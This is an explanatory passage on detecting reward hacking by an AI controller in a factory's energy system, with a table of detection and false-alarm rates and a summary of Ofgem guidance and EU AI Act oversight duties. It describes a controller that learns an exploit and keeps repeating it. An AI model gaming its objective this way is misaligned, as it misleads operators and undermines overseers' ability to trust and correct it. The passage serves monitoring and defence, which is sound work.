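| Share of episodes hacked | Hacks caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21.3% | 1,740 | 479 | 78% |
| 1% | 82 | 603 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 609 | 1% |

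If each day counted as an episode, the factory would get a false alarm about every 16 days. If hacking occurred on one day in a thousand, nearly every alarm would be false, and staff would soon ignore them.

A controller that has learned an exploit will probably repeat it, so hacking may continue for days rather than occur on scattered single days. Suppose the factory reacts only to at least five alarms in a week. If the alarms were independent, it would catch 88% of weeks of constant hacking and react to fewer than one normal week in 50,000. In practice, false alarms would cluster, for example in a week of unusual weather, so the factory would react to normal weeks far more often than that. A detector is most useful for choosing which days an engineer examines, and a lack of alarms does not show that the objective is sound.

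### What regulators ask

In May 2025, Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. The guidance creates no new legal duties, and existing ones still apply. Ofgem asks companies to match their governance, risk management and staff skills to the risks of each use.

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people, property or the infrastructure itself. Software that decides when to shut down an overheating gas network might be one, but a controller that only lowers a factory's energy bill probably is not.

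Providers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, test it against measures and thresholds they set in advance, keep automatic logs and make human oversight possible. Companies that use such systems must monitor them and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to safety components in energy supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as some machinery.
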